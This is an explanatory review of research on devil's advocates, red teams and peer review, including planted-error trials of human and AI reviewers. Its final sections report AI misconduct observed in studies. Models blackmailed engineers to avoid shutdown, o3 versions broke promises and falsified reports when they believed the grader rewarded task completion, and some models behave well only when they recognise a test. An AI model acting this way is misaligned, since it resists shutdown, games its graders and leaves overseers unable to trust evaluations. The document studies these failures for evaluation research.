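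Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, describe a task in which a group makes a provisional decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. The researchers then offer the group more information, such as experts' evaluations, with a sentence on each item that shows which option it supports. The group chooses what to read. Groups whose members agree tend to choose mainly items that support their decision.

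Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be an important part of the explanation. A group that has just discovered a disagreement is probably less sure of its decision and more willing to read the case against it. A devil's advocate gives the group less reason to doubt its decision, because they are only playing a part.

Kerschreiter and colleagues also tested whether expecting an opponent is enough. They formed 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants and 41 groups of school students. Members of each group held the same view on a question such as whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army. Some groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision, while others expected a written debate in which they would have to refute arguments against it. Each group could request up to five articles on either side.

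Students who expected to write an essay requested an average of 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones, while students who expected a debate requested slightly more opposing articles. The sergeants requested 1.3 more supporting articles than opposing ones before an essay and 1.7 more before a debate, so expecting an opponent didn't make their requests more balanced. A further experiment suggested that confidence explained the difference. Moderately confident groups prepared for a debate by reading the other side, but highly confident groups didn't. An announced opponent may therefore have the least effect on the groups that are most certain, even when they are wrong.

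These experiments measured what groups read, but Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether groups got the right answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, the researchers divided the facts among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew.

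| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts and stopped talking once its members found that their preferences matched.

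An earlier experiment of this kind, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. Groups given conflicting information chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups given information that favoured one wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their experiment the sounder test, partly because the way Stasser and Titus divided the information didn't reliably produce the intended disagreements.

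The last row of the table suggests another remedy. The groups failed mainly because members didn't pool their facts, and every group whose members already had the facts chose the best candidate. A chair could ask all members to write down what they know, and circulate their answers, before anyone states a preference. This might help more than disagreement did, since 74% of the groups that disagreed without a supporter of the best candidate still chose the wrong one.

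Assigning a devil's advocate may still help a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two options to see whether they would persist with a losing one. Groups persisted less when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier to keep raising an objection that someone already held.

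### Why Schwenk's results look better

Other research is more favourable to assigned critics. The best-known summary, a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, later reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy. Case and field studies were more favourable to dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan.

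These findings are compatible with Nemeth's. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth was mainly interested in how a devil's advocate compares with a sincere dissenter. Both would be right if, for example, groups made good decisions 50% of the time without a critic, 60% with a devil's advocate and 70% with a sincere dissenter.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Schwenk looked at the quality of judgments, Nemeth looked at the thoughts and solutions people produced, and the 2002 experiment measured what groups chose to read. An improvement in one needn't bring an improvement in another, since a group can read only one side and still be right, or think of ten creative solutions and pick a bad one.

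Whether dissent is assigned or sincere probably matters least when the critic knows something useful that others can check. If a sales forecast relies on last year's prices, a devil's advocate who points this out can improve it as much as a sincere dissenter can, because anyone can check the prices. Nemeth's experiments measured what listeners thought of for themselves after hearing the same arguments, and there the critic's sincerity did make a difference. A manager who wants a plan checked for mistakes may therefore do well to assign someone the job, but shouldn't expect this to make people who have already decided more open to other views.

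Some of the benefit in Schwenk's studies may come from structure rather than criticism. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note in their 2006 paper that techniques such as devil's advocacy also structure the discussion, which could improve decisions by itself. Brainstorming and the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, need no appointed opponent, yet Fjermestad lists both among the other procedures that have improved the work of face-to-face teams. To show that the opposition matters, researchers would have to compare devil's advocacy with an equally long and structured procedure that has no opponent.

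### Red teams in military and intelligence work

Sunstein and Hastie argue in *Creating contrarian teams* that devil's advocates disappoint partly because they have little reason to press hard, since they have done their job even if the group wins the argument. Nemeth removed this problem by giving every critic the same script, so the gap between assigned and sincere critics may be wider in a real committee.

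Sunstein and Hastie prefer red teams to devil's advocates. Some red teams play an enemy and try to defeat a plan in a simulation, while others build the strongest case against a proposal, as a devil's advocate would. They think that several critics are harder to dismiss than one, and that red teams work best when their members sincerely want to find mistakes and have clear incentives to do so. They say research shows that red teams are more effective, but *Creating contrarian teams* doesn't identify the research.

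Zenko's *Red Team* is a collection of red-teaming cases. A team from Sandia National Laboratories helped find security weaknesses at the site where the US government releases its jobs report. The CIA set up the Red Cell just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to give senior officials unconventional analysis. Red teams also examined the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

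Millennium Challenge 2002 best shows how a red team can fail. This three-week US war game took two years and $250 million to prepare. Within minutes of the start, the red team overwhelmed the US forces with explosive-laden speedboats and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. The organizers refloated the sunken ships and started again. Later they forbade the red team to fire on incoming troop transports and made it leave its air defences in the open, where US forces could easily destroy them. An official review found that the result had been scripted.

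The red team in this case was highly motivated and had found a way to win, but it had no power over the rules, which were controlled by the people whose plans it was testing. Zenko therefore stresses that leaders must want the criticism and be ready to act on it, and he looks for a middle ground between a red team the organization controls and one it ignores.

These cases show that red teams can find problems an organization has missed, and that the organization can stop them from doing so. The cases don't show how often red teams find real problems, how many false alarms they raise, or whether independent reviewers with the same time and access would have done as well. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one correct answer can't show whether the red teams improved anybody's estimate. Even officials at the US Army's red-team school at Fort Leavenworth told Zenko they weren't sure how successful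 a decade of their work had been.

Zenko's examples of missing red teams depend even more on hindsight. In 1998 the United States suspected that the Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan was linked to chemical weapons and to bin Laden, and fired cruise missiles at it without seriously questioning the factory's purpose. Zenko also cites a study that found US public companies could have avoided nearly half of their major failures over 25 years if they had been more aware of the risks. A red team might have warned them, but it might also have warned against many plans that succeeded. Skeptic notes that a thorough business war game can cost more than half a million dollars, usually with no visible effect on profits.

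### Using a grid instead of an opponent

Intelligence analysts also use structured techniques that need no opponent. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

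Suppose the question is whether a factory makes medicines or chemical weapons. The grid shows that armed guards at the gate do little to decide between the two, because either chemical weapons or a valuable stock of medicines could need guards. Keeping the alternatives in view until the end is meant to prevent the premature conclusion that worried Fuller.

In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, this grid did not make people's choice of evidence significantly more balanced. One possible reason is that the person with the bias also fills in the grid. Engel and Glöckner's interns downgraded evidence against their own side, and someone who did that would enter the downgraded assessment in the grid. The grid can also mislead a careful analyst who counts two reports from the same informant as two pieces of evidence.

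The participants in that experiment weren't intelligence analysts, and the researchers measured balance rather than accuracy. They also didn't compare the grid with a red team. Their result is a reason to doubt that this procedure removes bias, but not to think that an opponent would.

### ChatGPT as a defence lawyer's assistant

Assigning a side is especially easy with a language model, since the user just writes it into the prompt. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences, varied the suspects' names and races, and made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional search or a fact that ruled out the crime. The model wrote more than 140,000 memos, each as an assistant to either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer.

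Each memo came with a score, and in the more detailed prompts a score above 50 out of 100 pointed towards prosecution. The original reports averaged about 80 for the prosecutor's assistant and 74 for the defence lawyer's, according to the researchers' regression estimates. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the defence score by 4 to 6 points, but a severe flaw lowered it by 35, to about 39.

Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards prosecution even when it works for the defence, but the wording of their prompts makes this less clear. They asked the defence lawyer's assistant to predict what the prosecutor would do, not to argue for dismissal. A good defence lawyer might also predict that a prosecutor would press a weak case, so a score of 74 doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to oppose the prosecution. The result does show that naming a side in a prompt isn't enough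 to make a model oppose the other side, and that the user also has to ask for the opposing case. The model is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models' behaviour.

Some of the memos contain errors that are harder to excuse. The detailed defence prompt asked for the strengths and weaknesses of the client's case. In one shoplifting case, the police report mentioned that the defendants had paid for the items, but the memo left this out and listed leaving without paying as a weakness in their defence.

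## How many errors peer reviewers find

Journal referees are usually independent reviewers, so trials of peer review show how many errors people catch when nobody has asked them to act as opponents. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, counts 52 published experiments on scientific evaluation. In the most useful ones for this question, researchers planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the referees reported.

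### From referee to editor

Referees advise editors, who make the decision. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes the process at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. Editors choose which manuscripts to send out, usually to two clinicians or to a clinician and a statistician or epidemiologist. After reading the reports, they reject some papers and return the rest to their authors with the referees' suggestions. In 2007 they rejected 186 of 328 manuscripts before review and only 24 of the other 142 afterwards, so most rejections involved no referee.

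In 2014, at least three reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported on each paper to an "area chair". The area chairs and programme chairs then settled the decisions in video calls, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* says people referee because a supervisor asks them to, because they want to keep up with the field, or out of altruism, and notes that most do it without training or reward. These motives don't favour acceptance or rejection, but they give a busy person little reason to spend an evening checking a table. Some referees may also have less innocent motives, such as protecting a theory of their own. An editor who reads a short, confident report can't easily tell what the referee missed.

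### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1994 Baxt and colleagues, most of them editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, made up a study claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. For example, the supposed experimenters had flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment to use the next day. The journal's reviewers returned 203 reports, which on average failed to mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

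In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33% of them.

Some of these reviewers received training between the first paper and the second. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared a full-day workshop, a self-taught package and no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors, the self-taught group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each group's starting performance.

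Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. All the papers in the trial were poor enough to deserve rejection, so the results can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or just harsher.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback from editors. It found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

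Making reviewers more accountable didn't help either. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the BMJ had already accepted. They asked some reviewers to sign their reports and hid the authors' names from some. Reviewers in each group found between 1.7 and 2.1 errors on average.

These figures probably understate what reviewers notice because, as Boudreau points out, the researchers counted only errors that reviewers wrote down. In two letters to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh and Wells dispute the claim by Richard Smith, a former BMJ editor, that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh had been an unwitting reviewer in one of the BMJ's planted-error experiments. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. Her report gave the editors enough to reach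 a verdict, but it would have scored at most three out of eight in the experiment.

Boudreau also notes that only 15 of the 203 migraine reviewers recommended acceptance, though some of the others may have asked for revisions rather than rejection. If an editor drew three of the 203 at random, the chance that a majority would favour acceptance is roughly 1.5%. He concludes that peer review works better for filtering out unacceptable papers than for ranking good ones.

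Editors can also combine reports. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, together they would find 64% of the errors. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. For example, suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 29% of the errors, but three reviewers together find only 54%. Adding reviewers would therefore help considerably even if none of them acted as an opponent, but finding the hard errors would require another method.

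To filter out errors, peer review also needs editors who act on the reports. A motivated critic makes no difference at a journal that will publish the paper anyway. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of an obviously flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it.

### Errors and recommendations

In both the migraine study and the BMJ trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. In the BMJ trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed that its randomization was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

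Most obviously, finding errors may lead people to reject a paper. A reviewer who already dislikes a paper may also search harder for errors, or write down problems that would otherwise have seemed too small to mention. Expertise could also explain the link, because someone who knows a lot about clinical trials is likely both to notice bad randomization and to have strict standards. Greenhalgh's letter describes the opposite effect, where a quick decision to reject shortens the list of errors. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper.

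Two experiments could help separate these explanations. Boudreau suggests giving reviewers versions of a paper with different, randomly chosen sets of errors, which would show how much the errors affect the verdict. To test the reverse, researchers could tell a random half of the reviewers to argue for rejection and see whether those reviewers found more errors. Researchers would also need sound papers to check for false alarms. This second experiment would directly test whether opposition improves peer review, but none of the planted-error trials described here included it.

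### Positive results and weaker scrutiny

Emerson and colleagues (2010) showed that a paper's results can affect how closely referees check the rest of it. They wrote two versions of a paper about a fictitious trial of antibiotics given around joint and spine surgery. One treatment worked better than the other in the first version, while the second showed no clear difference. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five planted errors, as Science News' *Journal bias* explains. At two orthopaedic journals, 210 reviewers each read one version.

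| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found twice as many errors when the result was null as when it was positive, but even then they found only 17% of them. They also gave different scores to identical methods sections. The missed errors reflect bias as well as noise, because they make positive results more likely to pass review.

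In a 1977 experiment by Mahoney, about 31% of reviewers noticed a planted contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, compared with 71% when they didn't. Boudreau warns against relying on these figures, because Mahoney divided only 67 reviews among five versions of the paper. Science News reports that the Danish editor Povl Riis found that Scandinavian reviewers rated a paper more highly, and missed more of its planted errors, when they read it in English than when they read it in their own language.

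Nothing suggests the orthopaedic reviewers stood to gain from either result, so independence evidently didn't protect them from this bias. An assigned critic might check a positive paper as hard as a null one. The journal could instead hide the results from reviewers, or decide whether to publish before anyone knows them. Emerson's experiment gives a reason to try all three but doesn't show which would work best.

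### Statisticians, librarians and checklists

*Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (2007) describes a trial at the journal *Medicina Clínica* that randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to receive an additional statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the referees use a reporting checklist, both or neither. Two assessors who didn't know the assignments scored each manuscript before and after review.

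The statistical reviewer raised manuscript scores by an extra 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). This gain is modest, since initial scores had a standard deviation of about 19. Suggesting a checklist added only 0.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Boudreau points out that papers with a statistical reviewer also had one more reviewer than the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra attention. A fairer test would replace one of the clinicians with a statistician. The trial also measured how well papers reported their methods, which is different from whether their conclusions were right.

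In the trial Cobo and colleagues reported in 2011, a senior statistician went through the checklist himself and wrote a review of what was missing. Each review took him about 41 minutes. Of the papers that received one, 43% improved, compared with 20% of those with only ordinary reviews. The difference in average quality was not quite statistically significant. Together, the two trials suggest that checklists help when somebody has to apply them, but not when an editor merely recommends them.

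A 2025 trial at three BMJ journals added librarians to check how reviews of existing research had searched the literature. Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that the librarians had not measurably improved the papers' reporting. Boudreau disagrees, because the researchers scored only papers that reached a revised version, and editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject a paper after the first round of review if they had tried to recruit a librarian for it. If the librarians exposed the worst searches and editors rejected those papers, the scores would leave out much of the librarians' contribution. The objection seems reasonable, though the trial doesn't show whether the additional rejections were correct.

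Neither the statisticians nor the librarians gained from a rejection. They had specialist knowledge and a specific part of the paper to check, which a referee asked for general comments may lack.

### Two committees and the same papers

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions, 170 papers, to two separate committees. They repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In both years, rerunning the review process would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

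The two figures are compatible because most submissions are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23. Each committee then accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, or 46% of its list. Committees that picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38 on average, so the reviewers did better than chance but were far from consistent.

Disagreement between the two committees measures noise. It can't reveal a bias that both share, such as a preference for positive results, because they would agree on the mistake. It also can't show which committee was right when they disagreed. More reviewers per paper would reduce the noise, and there is no obvious reason those reviewers would have to be opponents.

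Some disagreement between reviewers may also be legitimate. Boudreau argues that specialists notice different strengths and weaknesses, especially in research at the edge of current knowledge. Ratings from two independent reviews of grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation correlated at roughly 0.60 to 0.66, which is consistent with both a shared view of quality and a good deal of chance.

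### What referees leave out and get wrong

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined the reviews of 3,900 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. It sorted the reviewers' comments into 23 topics, such as experiments, writing and comparison with earlier methods. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 topics, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.2. Some topics don't matter for every paper, but the gap between one reviewer and the whole group helps explain why a second reviewer often finds something new.

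Deng and colleagues also looked for false alarms, which the planted-error trials of human reviewers mostly did not measure. They used AI to find review comments that a paper's authors had disputed, then checked whether the meta-review (a senior reviewer's summary) supported the authors or the reviewer. They identified at least one mistaken comment this way in 76% of papers and 37% of reviews. Most of the disputes came from reviewers misunderstanding the paper or missing a detail.

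Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-review is only a rough guide to who was right, but the result still supports giving authors a right of reply. Authors know their paper best and have a strong motive to expose a wrong objection, so editors can use their replies to correct false alarms without appointing anyone to attack the paper.

### Longer reviews get better ratings

Conferences sometimes ask people to rate reviews, and researchers use these ratings to decide whether a new way of reviewing works. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether padding affects the ratings. They lengthened ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews from 200–300 words to 600–850 by repeating instructions and copying in the reviewed paper's abstract. The padded versions averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

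Authors also gave higher ratings to reviews of their own papers that recommended acceptance. These averaged 4.65, compared with 3.24 for reviews that recommended rejection, even though the researchers had matched the reviews on ratings from non-authors. Ratings are therefore a poor way to compare adversarial with ordinary reviewers. An adversarial reviewer might be rated higher for writing more and lower for recommending rejection, without finding more or fewer real errors.

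### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 errors

Planted-error experiments are much easier to run with AI reviewers, because researchers can give many systems the same papers and include clean copies. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, with at most four errors in each altered copy. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant.

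Zubeldia and colleagues tested three language models with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions on what to check. They also tested one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers. Their own system, Skepthical, uses models from three companies and has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. The table shows the share of planted errors each system found.

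| System and prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
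| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

The choice of model made the largest difference, about 50 percentage points with the short prompt. Most of this gap came from mathematical and numerical errors. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors with the short prompt, while Gemini found 2%. GPT-5.5 apparently checked equations even when asked only for a referee report.

Detailed instructions reduced the gap between the best and worst models to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning. Some of the original gap therefore came from differences in what the models checked, and the rest probably came from ability. OpenReviewer-8B, a much smaller model, found less than 2% of the errors in each field even though it was trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews.

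Access to tools made little difference with the short prompt, because Claude Code just read the paper and replied. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs on the astrophysics papers. Its detection rate there was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical ones than that of Claude Opus 4.7 with the same instructions and no tools. Tools brought no significant gain on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check.

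Retrieving sources helped when the model hadn't already learned their contents. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, because the other systems seemed to have learned enough of the literature to detect many false citations without retrieving the papers. As with the human referees' checklists, a check was more useful when the reviewer was required to do it.

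Skepthical's overall advantage is less certain. A shorter version of the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's score in astrophysics to 68.9%, which is not significantly below Skepthical's. Other language models judged which errors each system had found, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper.

These figures are not directly comparable with the BMJ reviewers' 30%, because the errors and papers were different. Human referees also leave out problems they consider too small to mention, and some of the errors in the AI experiment were typos. The AI results are better evidence of what improves a reviewer than of how AI and human reviewers compare. Instructions on what to check raised Claude Code's detection rate by more than 30 percentage points in both fields, without a rival system or any reward for a negative verdict.

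### False alarms and excess criticism

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on clean copies of the papers and measured the share of its complaints that were clearly false. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of complaints rather than of sound papers. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. For the single models with detailed instructions, the share ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable and made up half of all the false ones.

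Comparing reviewers requires both the number of false complaints and their share of all complaints, because the share can rise even when the number falls. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9. But they also reduced its total complaints from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, treat missed problems and unjustified criticism as separate errors because they have opposite remedies. A review that overlooks a missing comparison needs another criticism, while one that claims test data leaked into training, when the paper shows it didn't, needs that criticism removed.

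EquiReview-R starts from a draft review by E3, an AI reviewer that is good at finding problems. For each criticism, it collects the strongest evidence for and against, then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the criticism. After that, it searches for problems that the draft missed. Its developers tested it on 271 new papers, alongside a version of E3 that used about the same amount of computation to keep generating criticism.

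| | E3 | E3 with more computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a major problem missed | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with major unjustified criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Criticisms per review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

More computation alone produced longer reviews with slightly more unjustified criticism. EquiReview-R roughly halved the unjustified criticism without missing more problems.

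The researchers also compared the last two systems on papers with planted problems and matching clean papers. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the problems and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean papers. E3 with more computation found 96.7% and raised false concerns about 10.8%. The *d′* was about 3.6 for EquiReview-R and 3.1 for E3, so a higher threshold for raising concerns doesn't fully explain EquiReview-R's lower false-alarm rate.

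Other AI models decided which criticisms were justified, so the percentages depend partly on their judgment. The comparison with equal computation is still informative because the same models assessed both systems. It suggests that a system that readily finds faults becomes much more useful when a second step checks them. That step weighs evidence on both sides and doesn't need an opponent to argue for the paper, although AI systems can also review by arguing with each other.

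### AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI review at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. For the 2026 meeting, the organizers gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, wrote a review, and then criticized and revised that review. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations, and people made all the decisions.

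Biswas and colleagues tested the system on published papers with 783 planted weaknesses. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. The stage that searched for weaknesses in a paper's significance found 53% of the relevant ones, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Like human referees, the system sometimes detected a problem but left it out of the report. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how many false complaints came with the extra findings.

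In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for finding technical errors, but lower for avoiding trivial complaints and mistakes in the reviews themselves. The ratings may overstate the quality of the AI reviews. Respondents often found them too long, and Goldberg's experiment suggests that length alone raises ratings. Authors also dislike reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews never recommended it. This may partly explain why authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did.

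The AI reviews seem to have had a limited effect on opinions. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. About 47% agreed that it raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) judges each criticism separately, which avoids some of the problems with general ratings. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. On a combined measure of all three, AI reviewers did better than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, although the AI comments were less reliably correct.

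AI reviewers also repeated one another's comments far more than human reviewers did. A journal that replaced three human referees with three AI ones would therefore get less varied criticism, and the AI reviewers would probably also overlap in the errors they missed.

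## Red-teaming and audits when a fault may be hidden

A manuscript doesn't change while referees read it, so a planted error stays where the researchers put it. An AI model is harder to evaluate because its developer can keep training it until it passes. Training against a known test favours models that do well on that test, whatever they do elsewhere. This is probably the best argument that evaluation needs an opponent, since an opponent can test behaviour that the training didn't cover.

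### Training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on a test of such dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced the rate to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

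Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well on the test as training on similar dilemmas. But the two models differed in ways that the test scores didn't show. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained to give advice did best on a broader assessment.

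The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

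These results are good evidence against relying on a test the developer has trained for, but weaker evidence that an opponent is needed, because Anthropic ran the separate audits itself. A school solves much the same problem by setting a new exam every year, without anyone who wants the pupils to fail. But a separate audit works only until someone trains for it too, and a developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to do so.

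### Behaving well for the grader

New test cases may not be enough if a model has learned to do whatever it predicts a test will reward. In reinforcement learning, a "grader", often an automated program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to do what its developer wants or what the grader rewards, and its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

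Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each version on documents in which these preferences were swapped.

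Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

In a test that clearly rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time and the early version 24%, so an evaluator who used only that test would conclude that the late version was more honest. The order would reverse if the grader seemed to want the task finished. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator.

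The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. They had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in another model, the cause might be the documents rather than the model.

If a model does behave this way, a red team may not help much, because it is also a kind of grader. A model that recognizes an attack as a test may behave as well for the red team as for anyone else. Højmark and colleagues exposed the difference by changing what the model had learned about its grader, which they could do only because they had permission to train it.

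### What an AI red team does

A red team can still find much that fixed tests miss. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes the aim of red-teaming as going beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete products. A benchmark might count how many of 500 dangerous questions a model refuses, while a red team might check whether the finished product, with its search tool and access to a company's files, can leak a customer's address.

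In the early 2020s, people used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises that developers and others had made public, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what the team should report. Some experts had six or seven months, while members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people with little time kept producing the same kind of harmful output because it was easy, so many successful attacks could come from only a few faults.

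All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half led to published examples of the findings. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that a developer's own team might never recommend stopping a release because of its conflicting interests, while an outside team might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They concluded that treating red-teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater".

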